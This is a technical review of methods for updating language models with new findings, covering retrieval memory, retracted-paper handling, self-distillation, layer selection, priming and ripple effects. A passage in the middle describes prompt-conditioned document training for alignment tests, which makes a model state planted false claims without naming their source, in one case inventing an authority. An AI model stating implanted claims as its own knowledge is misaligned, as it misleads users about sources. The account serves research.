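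The researchers tested ERASE on a stream of 1,149 news articles and on generated conversations in which people's circumstances change. It was 7 to 13 points more accurate than ordinary retrieval with Mixtral-8x7B and 6 to 10 points more accurate with Llama-3-8B. In the conversations, it helped most with facts that had changed at least twice. Accuracy on facts that had never changed fell slightly, from 86.0 to 82.0 percent with Mixtral, mainly because splitting text into separate facts introduced errors.

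ERASE did not clearly help when a document only implied a change. If someone mentions a new job, for example, their former colleagues' lists of coworkers also need updating. Its search often failed to find all the affected facts. A trial report could likewise overturn advice stored under a disease it doesn't name.

ERASE used about 42,000 tokens to add a piece of conversation, as many as it used to answer 25 questions. That is reasonable if people ask far more questions than there are new papers. For small collections, it may be simpler to put everything in the prompt. With the whole conversation in the prompt, Mixtral correctly answered 75.7 percent of questions about facts that had changed at least twice, compared with 57.9 percent for ERASE. But each question used more than four times as many tokens as with ERASE, and the approach didn't scale to the news articles.

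### Retracted papers and live search

Journals now retract about two papers per 1,000 each year, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026), and the Retraction Watch database lists about 61,000 retractions from 2010 to 2025. Models rarely recall these retractions. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that had been retracted at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. GPT OSS 120B identified 18 percent as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16 percent and DeepSeek R1 70B 12 percent. The models wrongly identified sound papers as retracted in 28 of about 48,800 answers.

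Those models ran offline. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity can search the web, so they can look up a paper's status, but they often don't. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste (*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, 2026). ChatGPT called one study the most directly relevant, without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017.

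Search tools built for researchers have also cited retracted papers without warning. In 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four of them questions based on 21 retracted papers (the AI Incident Database reproduces the article). Elicit cited five, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without a warning. Consensus has since begun using retraction data. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles, including by asking directly whether the articles had been retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, handling eight correctly. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS handled none fully correctly.

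A tool that rarely relies on retracted papers isn't necessarily checking for retractions. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested chatbots with questions about 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted work, compared with 53 for Grok 3 and one for DeepSeek. But ChatGPT-4o was also the best at identifying the paper in question, so the others may have relied on less retracted work because they failed to find it.

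*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for such systems:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without warning / all papers cited as support)

An answer scores 0.9 if two of its 20 supporting citations are to retracted papers and carry no warning. Because retractions are rare, a system that never checks for them could score about 0.998 on ordinary questions. The test is therefore informative only on topics where retractions are common.

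The most direct remedy is to check every paper against a retraction database and include the result in the prompt. Three papers in Thelwall's comparison set had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and models given the full text identified the retraction in eight of nine cases. The sample is tiny, but the result contrasts with training on documents, where Slocum and colleagues found that a notice of falsehood barely weakened most implanted claims. The database check needs repeating, since a journal may retract a paper years after it enters the collection. It must also cover PDFs that users upload, since an old copy of a paper carries no notice of a later retraction. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* identifies these uploads as a blind spot.

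## Combining training with text supplied in the prompt

A model given a trial report in its prompt must process the report again for every question, while a model trained on the report can't point to its source. Researchers have combined training and prompting in three ways. One is to train the model on a finding and still supply the text with each question. Another is to train it to make better use of search results. The third is to train it on answers it gave with the text in its prompt, until it no longer needs the text.

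### Training on a finding and supplying it as well

In principle, combining the two methods lets the model take the details and the source from the 2026 trial report in the prompt, and still answer "drug A" from its weights if the search fails. *SCIENCEMETER* tests this combination on research papers.

But training a model on findings can make it worse at using them when they are supplied in the prompt. In *MixSD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught three Qwen3 models facts about an invented world, such as who works for whom. They also asked the models about these facts with the relevant statements in the prompt, mixed with 50 others about the same entities. Before training, the 1.7B model answered every question correctly. After ordinary fine-tuning on question-answer pairs, it recalled 99 percent of the facts without the statements, but answered only 9 percent of the questions correctly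 with them. The same training lowered the 8B model's score with the statements in the prompt from 98 to 77 percent, but raised the 4B model's from 84 to 96 percent.

The test required step-by-step reasoning, an ability the 1.7B model had mostly lost. Its GSM8K score fell from 80.4 to 9.8 percent. Good recall without the text is weak evidence that a trained model will work with retrieval, so a developer should test both. Retractions also become harder, because deleting the report from the collection leaves the finding in the weights.

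### Training a model to use supplied text

Retrieval-aware training gives the model practice at ignoring irrelevant passages that a search returns. In RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning), introduced in 2024, each training example contains a question, several passages and an answer that quotes the passage it relies on. Most of the passages are irrelevant. In some examples the relevant passage is missing, so the model has to answer from its weights.

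For the drug example, a developer could train the model on questions about older trials, each paired with the report on that trial and a few reports on other diseases. The developer would then add the 2026 report to the collection without further training. The new result would not be in the weights, so the answer would still depend on the search finding the report.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trains a model to use supplied text for a different purpose. Ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each claim. The paper's method, prompt-conditioned document training, needs only one run, after which the model should treat any claim in a marked part of the prompt as something it already knew:

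1. Generate thousands of false claims, and a few hundred documents that treat each claim as true.
2. Put the claim in a tag before each of its documents, and leave the tag out of the loss.
3. Add documents about true facts, so that the tag doesn't become a sign of falsehood.
4. Add ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an unrelated claim in the tag. These teach the model to leave irrelevant claims out of its answers.

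The main measure is how often a response acts on the claim without mentioning the tag. On simple questions about claims it had not trained on, Qwen3-8B had a rate of 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Adding documents about the same claims helped less. In a smaller test with 40 claims, increasing the documents per claim from 100 to 500 raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and rates were lower on claims from two public datasets.

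Claims about events after the model's training cutoff remained weakly implanted, because the model tended to attribute them to the prompt. Slocum and colleagues, however, had found such claims among the easiest to implant with ordinary document training. This weakness is a serious drawback for adding new findings, since nearly all of them date from after the cutoff.

The method did less damage to the model's ability to tell real entities from invented ones. The researchers compared the probability that models gave to the word "real" for 24 real entities and for fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. The model updated with this method kept most of the original gap between the two groups, while models trained on documents about a single claim lost it.

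Even so, the method is poorly suited to scientific findings. It was designed for alignment tests, to make a model state a claim without naming the prompt as its source. In one published example, the model also invented an authority to support the claim.

### Using the prompted model as a teacher

To distill the 2026 trial into the weights, the teacher is the model with the report in its prompt, and the student is the same model without it. For each token of an answer, training compares their probabilities:

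loss = Σ D(qₜ, pₜ), averaged over questions and answers

Here qₜ is the teacher's probability distribution for token t, pₜ is the student's, and D measures the difference between them. Unlike continued pretraining, distillation mainly changes the student's prediction of the better drug's name, because the report barely changes the teacher's predictions for routine phrases. Distillation can also preserve uncertainty. If the teacher gives "A" a probability of 0.9, the student's target is 0.9 rather than 1.

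D is usually one of two versions of the KL divergence:

forward KL = Σ qᵥ log(qᵥ / pᵥ)

reverse KL = Σ pᵥ log(pᵥ / qᵥ)

Both sums run over every token v in the vocabulary, and both reach zero when the student matches the teacher. They differ in how strongly they push up a token that the student considers unlikely. The slope with respect to the token's score is pᵥ − qᵥ for forward KL, and pᵥ(log(pᵥ / qᵥ) − reverse KL) for reverse KL. Suppose "A" and "B" are the only options and the teacher gives "A" 0.9:

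| Student's probability for "A" | Slope with forward KL | Slope with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.70 | −0.57 |
| 0.01 | −0.89 | −0.07 |
| 0.001 | −0.90 | −0.009 |

The reverse KL slope contains the factor pᵥ, so it is close to zero when the student gives "A" almost no chance. Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, point out that new facts consist of tokens the student considers this unlikely.

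### The teacher's text or the student's own

Either the teacher or the student can write the answers used for training. If the teacher writes them, the student learns to predict text that contains the finding, but it is not trained to continue from its own mistakes, as it must when answering users. If the student writes them, the teacher supplies its own next-token probabilities at each point in the student's text.

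In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) had the student model write the responses used in its training. They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's cutoff. Some test questions were directly about a disaster. Others depended on the new facts without naming them, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

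| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Continued pretraining | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Distillation on the student's own text | 89% | 98% |
| Right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

The distilled model performed almost as well as the model with the article in its prompt. Distillation took about four times as long as fine-tuning because the student model had to write new answers throughout training. The method depends on how well the model uses its prompt. On chemistry questions, a 3B model did worse with distillation than with fine-tuning, while a 14B model did seven points better. Student models sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" even though they had no text. The researchers mostly prevented this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss.

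A fact that the student never writes is hard to teach this way. Suppose the correct answer is a hazard ratio with its interval, "0.80 (0.68 to 0.94)", but the student starts with "0.95". The teacher can correct that number, but the rest of the answer still follows from it, so the student gets no practice at continuing from "0.80" until it has learned to write "0.80" itself. If the teacher writes the answer instead, the student can learn every part of it at once.

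Cho and colleagues taught 64 random codes to Qwen3-1.7B to separate the effect of which model writes the training text from the effect of which KL divergence is used. Training with reverse KL was slow whichever model wrote the text, and largely failed when the codes drew on many different characters. With forward KL, training on the teacher's text worked for codes of every length tested, up to 128 characters, but training on the student's own text collapsed once the codes were longer than a few dozen tokens.

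They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on each of 20 papers about language processing and 20 biomedical articles. The scores below run from 0 to 1. For the language-processing papers, they measure word overlap with the reference answer. For the biomedical articles, they measure how high the right answer ranks among up to five answers.

| Training | Language-processing papers | Biomedical articles |
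|---|---|---|
| None | 0.148 | 0.151 |
| Student's own text, reverse KL | 0.390 | 0.324 |
| Teacher's text, forward KL | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 0.485 | 0.446 |
| New teacher's text at every step, forward KL | 0.515 | 0.464 |
| Adaptive-policy distillation | 0.558 | 0.486 |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 0.764 | 0.748 |

Training on the student's own text ranked last among these methods here, which seems to contradict the disaster results. The choice of divergence explains much of the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method with reverse KL but found that forward KL worked best in practice. When Cho and colleagues used forward KL on the student's own text, the biomedical score rose from 0.324 to 0.450, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Starting from a fine-tuned model also helped the reverse KL version considerably,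 so a developer can train on the teacher's text first and then on the student's own text.

### Text written by both models

Several methods let the teacher write only the tokens that depend on the source. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the student writes until its next-token probabilities differ from the teacher's by more than a threshold. The teacher then writes the next token, and the student continues. For the drug trial, the student could write "Patients lived longer on drug", the teacher would add "A", and the student would finish the sentence. The loss includes both the student's and the teacher's tokens.

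This avoids training on text that teaches the student little. A student without the source soon drifts into generic statements, and a teacher that has to continue them mostly predicts the same next words as the student. On chemistry questions, their predictions differed 17 times less after token 512 of the student's answers than at tokens 5 to 8. Talaei and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on a fictional company's memo, articles about recent disasters, and chemistry. Compared with training on the student's own text, their method needed 48, 38 and 69 percent fewer tokens respectively, and its accuracy was at most 1.4 points lower.

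Adaptive-policy distillation makes the switch gradual. At each token it computes a gate

g = 1 − exp(−κ / τ)

where κ is the forward KL between teacher and student, and τ controls how readily the gate opens. The method draws the next token from a mixture that gives the teacher's probabilities a weight of g and the student's a weight of 1 − g. It weights forward and reverse KL in the loss the same way. In the two-drug example with τ = 0.3, a student that gives "A" a probability of 0.2 has a gate of 0.98, so the teacher's probabilities dominate. Once the student gives "A" 0.85, the gate falls to 0.04.

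A few tokens account for most of the benefit. When Cho and colleagues set τ to 10, the teacher had only 2 to 3 percent of the weight on average, yet the biomedical score rose from 0.324 to 0.444. Even the best version achieved only about 56 percent of the improvement from putting the article in the prompt. The test questions were mostly machine-written, and on the few written by people, most differences between methods were too small to be reliable.

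MixSD generates each token of the training text with probability λ from the version of the model without the fact in its prompt, and otherwise from the version with the fact. The student then trains on the finished text with the ordinary next-token loss. *MixSD* recommends λ = 0.3, at which the student learns most of the facts and the text stays close to what the model would normally write.

Random mixing is risky when a new finding contradicts an old one, because the version without the report will often write the old answer. Suppose that version gives the new answer, "A", a probability of 0.2 and the old answer, "B", 0.7, while the version with the report gives "A" 0.9 and "B" 0.1. At λ = 0.3, the training text gives "A" 69 percent of the time and "B" 28 percent. At λ = 0.7, it gives "A" 41 percent of the time and "B" 52 percent, so training would reinforce the result that the 2026 trial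 overturned.

*MixSD* tested updates that contradict what a model already knows, which the experiments with the other three distillation methods did not. On MQuAKE, a dataset of changes to facts the models already knew, the method's accuracy at λ = 0.3 was comparable to that of fine-tuning. The 4B and 8B models kept more than 90 percent of their general ability. MEMIT preserved general ability almost completely, but only 53 to 70 percent of its edits succeeded.

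### How much distillation forgets

The next table gives average scores on general tests of skills such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the tests differ between studies. The mixed text comes from MixSD at λ = 0.3 in the first two rows, from speculative self-distillation in the third and from adaptive-policy distillation in the last two.

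| Material and model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Distillation on the student's own text | Distillation on mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, Qwen3-1.7B | 56.5 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 39.9 |
| Invented facts, Qwen3-8B | 72.2 | 46.1 | 61.8 | 70.0 |
| Chemistry, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0 | 59.3 | 61.5 | 64.6 |
| Language-processing papers, Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 41.5 |
| Language-processing papers, Qwen3-8B | 69.1 | 65.8 | 67.0 | 66.4 |

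Mixed text did better than fine-tuning in four of the five rows, but not for Llama-3.1-8B. The student's own text did worse than fine-tuning for two of the models, so it doesn't reliably protect against forgetting. Some of the variation may come from differences in how the fine-tuning was done. The model trained on fixed answers from the dataset for the invented facts, but for the other material it trained on answers it had written itself with the source in its prompt, which should cause less forgetting.

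With the student's own text, the average in the chemistry row fell by 4.5 points, but 3.9 of those points come from IFEval, a test of following instructions. The IFEval score fell from 72.9 to 49.5, compared with a fall to 66.8 after speculative self-distillation. The model may therefore have lost little knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues reported no significant loss with the same model, data and set of general tests, so the result also seems to depend on details of the training run.

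### Letting the model choose which layers to train

Those experiments taught each model its material in one training run, but new papers keep appearing. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to choose which of its 28 layers to update for each new passage, up to a maximum of 10. The system attaches LoRA matrices to those layers, trains them on statements generated from the passage, and merges them into the model's weights.

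The model learns to choose by reinforcement learning. For each practice passage, it proposes ten lists, and the system tries each one and computes

reward = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average drop in accuracy on earlier passages

It keeps the best update and moves to the next passage. After 50 passages, the researchers go back to the starting model and train it to be more likely to generate the lists that earned higher rewards.

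| Method | Accuracy just after each passage | Accuracy on earlier passages after all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL, applied to one passage after another | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always training the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| Chosen layers, no penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Chosen layers, with the penalty | 35.4% | 20.5% |

The method caused far less forgetting than SEAL. But after 100 passages, the model answered fewer questions correctly than before it had seen any of them. Always training the last ten layers preserved almost as much knowledge, so choosing which layers to train mainly helped the model learn each new passage, not retain earlier ones.

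The results were better when the stream was a single long document. On documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the updated model averaged 42.3 percent without the text in its prompt, compared with 38.0 percent for the original model with the whole document in its prompt. On documents up to twice as long, the updated model scored 37.0 percent and the original scored 35.5 percent. These tests used only 40 of the shorter documents and 20 of the longer ones.

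### Recalling a passage before answering

RING, short for retrieval-internalized generation, stores a whole collection in the weights and trains the model to search it. At question time, the model writes out a relevant passage from memory and then answers with that passage in its context. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *RING*, start by copying the feed-forward part of each layer. The original becomes the basic expert, the copy becomes the knowledge expert, and a router chooses between them for each token. Training has three stages:

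1. Continued pretraining on the collection changes only two of the knowledge expert's three matrices. Some training examples let the model use the text on both sides of a section while predicting it.
2. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write a passage of about 200 tokens and then an answer. It changes only the router and the knowledge expert's third matrix, so the stored text stays intact.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for using the right format, reproducing the right passage and answering correctly.

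The collection held about 170,000 news articles from June and July 2025, after the cutoff of the Qwen3 models tested. These are the results on 10,000 questions in English:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 6.8% | 7.3% |
| Full continued training | 26.9% | 28.8% |
| RING | 35.1% | 41.2% |
| Best retrieval system | 39.5% | 38.3% |

RING beat the best retrieval system only with the larger model, and in Chinese it trailed with both models. Reinforcement learning mattered a great deal, since the 8B model reached only 28.4 percent without it, which suggests that the model had stored more than it could retrieve. With the 8B model, RING also produced its first token about ten times sooner than the best retrieval system. This somewhat overstates its speed advantage, because the first token belongs to the recalled passage and the answer comes later.

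Separating the experts reduced forgetting. When Xu and colleagues added up to 100,000 articles in stages, RING's accuracy stayed above 30 percent, while accuracy with full continued training fell from about 27 to 12 percent. Replaying old text only narrowed the gap.

For the drug question, RING could write out part of the 2026 report before recommending drug A, giving the reader something to check. However, the passage would come from the model's memory, and Xu and colleagues warn that it may distort the original. Removing a retracted trial would also require more training. A developer could compare each recalled passage with the original collection, but that would require the external search that RING was built to avoid.

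## How learning a new fact disturbs old knowledge

An update can teach a model the intended fact and still change its answers to other questions. Continued pretraining turns some right answers wrong, and a long series of weight edits can make the values in a matrix so large that the model fails. Learning even a single fact can have side effects. The model may give the new answer to questions where it is wrong, lose unrelated facts, or fail to update conclusions that depend on the new fact. It may also start making up answers about things it used to know.

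### New words in unrelated answers

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a fanciful text about hurricanes that names vermilion as the color of joy. Afterwards the model also used "vermilion" for the color of sand, polluted water and human skin. The researchers call this priming, a term from psychology.

To study it, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short texts. Each contains one of 12 keywords (three colors, three places, three jobs and three foods). The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain true statements through exaggerations and falsehoods to shuffled words. The researchers trained on one text at a time, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples while the model was learning something else, such as following instructions. They did this with PaLM 2, Gemma-2B and Llama-7B, and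 then computed

priming score = average over prompts of [p(keyword) after training / p(keyword) before training]

The prompts share only a theme with the text, for example "The color of the sand typically is". Suppose the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 on one prompt and from 0.0002 to 0.01 on another. The ratios are 200 and 50, so the score is 125, although the model would still produce "vermilion" only 1 or 2 percent of the time. So a high score doesn't always mean a wrong answer, but the keywords did appear more often when the researchers let the model generate text freely.

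The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword, at its place in the text, before training. Training usually caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and caused very little above that threshold. The pattern also held among texts with the same keyword, so rare words alone can't explain it. Three exposures, 20 batches apart, were enough to produce this pattern. Priming was much weaker on prompts with a different theme, such as jobs or countries.

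It is still unknown why surprising texts spread further. It might be because learning them takes a larger change in the model. In PaLM 2, priming did rise together with memorization over the first five training steps, but in Llama and Gemma the two did not rise together.

In the drug example, the model already gave "A" a probability of 0.2 after "lived longer on drug", so the threshold predicts little priming. Training on a report about a newly named drug is riskier, because the model would probably give the name a probability far below 0.001. After training, it might suggest the drug for diseases nobody has tested it on. A developer can check the name's probability before training by running the model once over the report.

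A number from a newly learned fact can also spread to other answers. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, trained PaLM-8B on a false passage that dated the arrival of mammals to 79 million years ago. The model then gave 79 for their running speed and the distance they traveled. False passages like this one primed other answers more than mundane or scrambled versions did, and the model remembered them for more than 10,000 further training steps. The study used only five false passages, but trial reports contain many numbers that could spread the same way.

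Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming. One, the "stepping-stone" method, rewrites the text so that related words lead up to the surprising one. For a false claim that ripe bananas are vermilion, the new version mentions the usual yellow, then a bright red-orange, then "vermilion". If this raises the keyword's probability from 0.0001 to 0.1, its contribution to the loss falls from 9.2 to 2.3. On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, the method cut the priming score by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2 and 50 percent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the texts. Plain rewrites and lists of consequences helped less. For a new drug, a developer could describe its class and how it works before naming it.

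The other method changes the update instead of the text. After training, it sets the largest 8 percent of weight changes back to zero. In PaLM 2, this cut priming by a median of 96 percent while leaving memorization largely intact, and Gemma and Llama gave similar results. The researchers found the effect by accident and can't explain it. The share to remove probably needs tuning, since removing 4 percent helped only mildly, and in the 2024 experiments removing the top 20 percent erased the new fact.

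### Contradictions and unrelated facts

*In Praise of Stubbornness* tested whether a new fact disturbs old knowledge more when it contradicts something the model has learned. The researchers trained the 2019 model GPT-2 small on 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 new ones that contradicted nothing it had learned. It still got about 93 percent of the old facts right. In a second experiment, they again taught it 2,000 old facts and 1,000 new ones, then trained it on statements that contradicted the 1,000 new ones. Accuracy on the 2,000 old facts, which were unrelated to these statements, fell to 18 percent.

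The researchers also tried fewer contradictions, and tried changing only the 8,000 neurons with the largest gradients for the new statements:

| Contradicting statements | Old facts correct, all weights trained | Old facts correct, 8,000 neurons trained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 59.6% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 54.2% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | 19.9% |

The model learned at least 96 percent of the contradicting statements in every case. Restricting training to neurons rarely used in earlier training preserved old facts well when the added facts were novel, but it did not prevent the damage from 1,000 contradictions. The larger models GPT-2 XL and GPT-J showed the same gap between novel and contradicting facts.

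In the table, ten contradicting facts did more damage than 1,000 when the researchers trained all the weights. If contradiction itself were the cause, ten should have done less. Training hard on so few statements may have been part of the problem, but the researchers did not run a matching test with ten novel facts. Contradicting facts also took twice as many passes to learn as novel ones when all the weights were trained. Longer training can't be the whole explanation, though, because LoRA runs with identical settings for both kinds of fact showed the same damage.

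If the difference is real, a developer would want to identify contradictions before training. A simple classifier could sort facts into novel, familiar and contradicting with about 95 percent accuracy, using GPT-2 small's internal activity and gradients. But real findings would be harder to sort, because many of the novel facts in the test involved obviously invented names, such as the Floating Academia of Zephyria.

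Recent models also lose old knowledge when an update contradicts what they have learned. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikidata, in which two facts are linked if they share a person, place or thing. They used LoRA to teach models false replacements, such as Lyon as the capital of France, then retested facts up to five links away from the replaced fact that the model had previously answered correctly. After an update, Qwen3.5-9B got 52 percent of them wrong, Qwen3.5-2B 38 percent, Qwen3.6-27B 34 percent and Gemma-4-31B 21 percent. The models made these errors even though 500 of the 650 training questions for each update were about other things.

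The damage fell most heavily on popular facts, meaning those whose answer is also the answer to many other questions in the network. Confusion between similar names explained little of it. The researchers therefore tried protecting a small set of popular facts during training, by minimizing

loss = loss on the update + 0.1 × Σ KL(original model ‖ updated model)

where the sum runs over 100 questions about those facts. They tested this with 100 updates at once, using questions that shared no names with the updates or the protected facts. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that became wrong:

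| Updates from | Model | No protection | Random facts protected | Popular facts protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9% | 76.4% | 72.1% |
| CounterFact | Gemma-4-31B | 76.5% | 68.5% | 55.7% |
| MQuAKE | Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7% | 48.3% | 41.4% |
| MQuAKE | Gemma-4-31B | 9.3% | 35.1% | 6.2% |

So contradicting updates can still ruin unrelated knowledge in a 31-billion-parameter model, at least with this training recipe. But the damage depends heavily on which updates are used, since Gemma lost 77 percent of its answers with one set and 9 percent with the other. Some of those losses could be changes of format, because an answer counts as wrong unless it exactly matches an accepted name. Zhang and colleagues taught the models no novel facts, so their results can't confirm that contradictions do more damage than novel facts.

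How a developer words later updates may matter as much as what those updates contradict. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, most of which conflicted with common knowledge. When they taught each fact by repeating a statement, the model could answer only 1 percent of questions about the first 19 facts after training on the twentieth, compared with 46 percent when they used 24 varied examples per fact.

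In a further test, they taught the model one fact and then ten more. Accuracy on the first fact was 8 to 9 percent when they taught the later ones by repetition and 44 to 48 percent when they used varied examples. The method used to teach the first fact made no clear difference. Repetition also changed the weights more, so some of the benefit of varied examples may come from changing the weights less. Even with varied examples, the model's average score on a small set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81 to 62 percent after twenty facts.

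### Old facts that training hides

Learning novel facts can also disturb old knowledge. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people, with no old text mixed in. The model's recall of old facts collapsed when it had learned almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined.

The old facts could come back without retraining because the model had never lost them. In a simplified network, Palit and colleagues give every fact a key that is partly its own and partly common to all facts, with α as the common share. Early in training, a step on the new facts moves the internal vector for every old fact by roughly the same amount:

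shift ∝ −α × average slope of the loss on the new facts

If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, their gradients point the same way and the resulting shift favors those answers on every question. Suppose a model scores "Paris" at 8 for an old question and the best of the new answers at 5. A shift that adds 4 to every new answer raises the best one to 9, above "Paris". But "Paris" still leads the other old answers by the same margin, and removing the shift makes it the top answer again.

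Training itself can remove the shift. The network rescales each vector to a fixed length, so a large common shift makes the differences between facts smaller. Distinguishing the new facts depends on those differences, so training then reduces the shift, and the old answers return. Small changes to the representations of individual facts continue to build up, and these later cause the old answers to fade.

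The model did not recover the old facts when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. A product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, so the shift kept helping with the new answers and training did not undo it. Removing the single strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts but lowered recall of the new ones. Removing a random direction had no effect. Medical findings probably behave more like the products than the invented people, because the type of disease is often a clue to the type of drug.

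This qualifies the claim that models absorb novel facts with little harm. It also means that testing a model partway through training could make hidden facts look erased. But Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, and chose new answers that did not overlap with the old ones. No experiment described here compares novel and contradicting facts in a recent large model under the same training, so the size of the difference in such models is unknown.

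### Consequences that stay out of date

If drug A replaces drug B for disease D, the model's other answers should change too. Researchers call these changes ripple effects. Dosing advice should follow drug A's schedule, and cost estimates should use the price of tablets instead of infusions. A summary of the evidence behind a guideline should include the 2026 trial, but the model shouldn't present drug A as the guideline's recommendation until the publisher revises the guideline.

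*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, an early benchmark for ripple effects with about 5,000 edits and six kinds of test. Other benchmarks from that year, such as MQuAKE, each tested a single kind of consequence. Across five models, three editing methods of the time usually changed the edited fact but failed most of the tests. Putting the new fact in the prompt did best, though it also left many errors.

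Newer editors have improved on some of the tests. *SUIT* (2025) reports these scores for 100 edits about well-known subjects, to which the table adds the drug example:

| Test | In the drug example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Drug B is inferior to drug A | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Facts about the new answer | The best treatment for disease D is a tablet | 26% | 48% | 50% |
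| Facts that lead to the edited subject | A clinic that treats only disease D should stock drug A | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Another name for the subject | The answer is the same under disease D's older name | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Other correct answers kept | Other approved drugs for disease D stay on the list | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Other facts about the subject kept | The cause of disease D stays the same | 22% | 60% | 50% |

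AlphaEdit and SUIT protect most old answers better than MEMIT, but none of the three methods answered any question correctly when the question began with a different subject. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) likewise found a large gap between recalling an edited fact and reasoning from it.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning stores a new fact as an answer to write out, in a form that the model can't use for a further lookup. For example, to say immediately whether the best treatment for disease D is a tablet, a model has to retrieve "drug A" internally and then look up what form it comes in. In the original model, supplying the right intermediate vector restored the final answer only if it arrived no later than the middle layers, where the second lookup begins. Fine-tuned models and models edited with CaKE each answered only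 about 30 percent of such questions correctly. The paper's own method, LEGIBLE, did better than the original model did when using its own knowledge on the same chains of facts.

A developer can also update the connected facts directly. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) edits a fact together with the others that should change. On questions needing two to four facts, Llama-3-8B scored 9.4 percent higher (relative) with this method than with the best rival. That score only compares the probabilities of the old and new answers. The method also requires someone to list the connected facts beforehand, which for drug A would mean finding every dose, price and recommendation that depends on the trial. Training on questions that use the new fact, as Gao and colleagues did, avoids much of this work and has produced much higher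 scores on reasoning.

### New facts and invented answers

Training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model hallucinate, or state false things as if they were true. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that models learn new facts more slowly than facts consistent with what they already know. Once a model has learned new facts, it may make more mistakes about older ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which the problem grew with the share of new knowledge in the training data.

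One explanation in that literature is that when a fine-tuned model gets a question it can't answer, it tends to imitate the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions during training. If those were all confident, it will probably answer confidently too. This is a particular problem for scientific updates, because nearly every training question is about something the model didn't know. Adding questions it can already answer, or examples where the right response is to admit not knowing, would lower the share of training examples that pair an unfamiliar question with a confident answer.

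Later work found that the effect depends on the names in the new facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model learned that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, and then gave false answers about real cities such as Milan. Learning that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece had no such effect, even when the model learned many such facts. The paper concludes that new facts interfere with stored ones that have similar internal representations, and that the model forgets more when these representations overlap more.

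This overlap is unavoidable with new medical findings, since a new cancer drug resembles existing ones in most respects. The paper proposes self-distillation, which allowed the model to learn new facts while keeping old ones. Freezing some weights also reduced hallucination, but it stopped the model from learning the new facts, so it suits fine-tuning meant only to teach a task.

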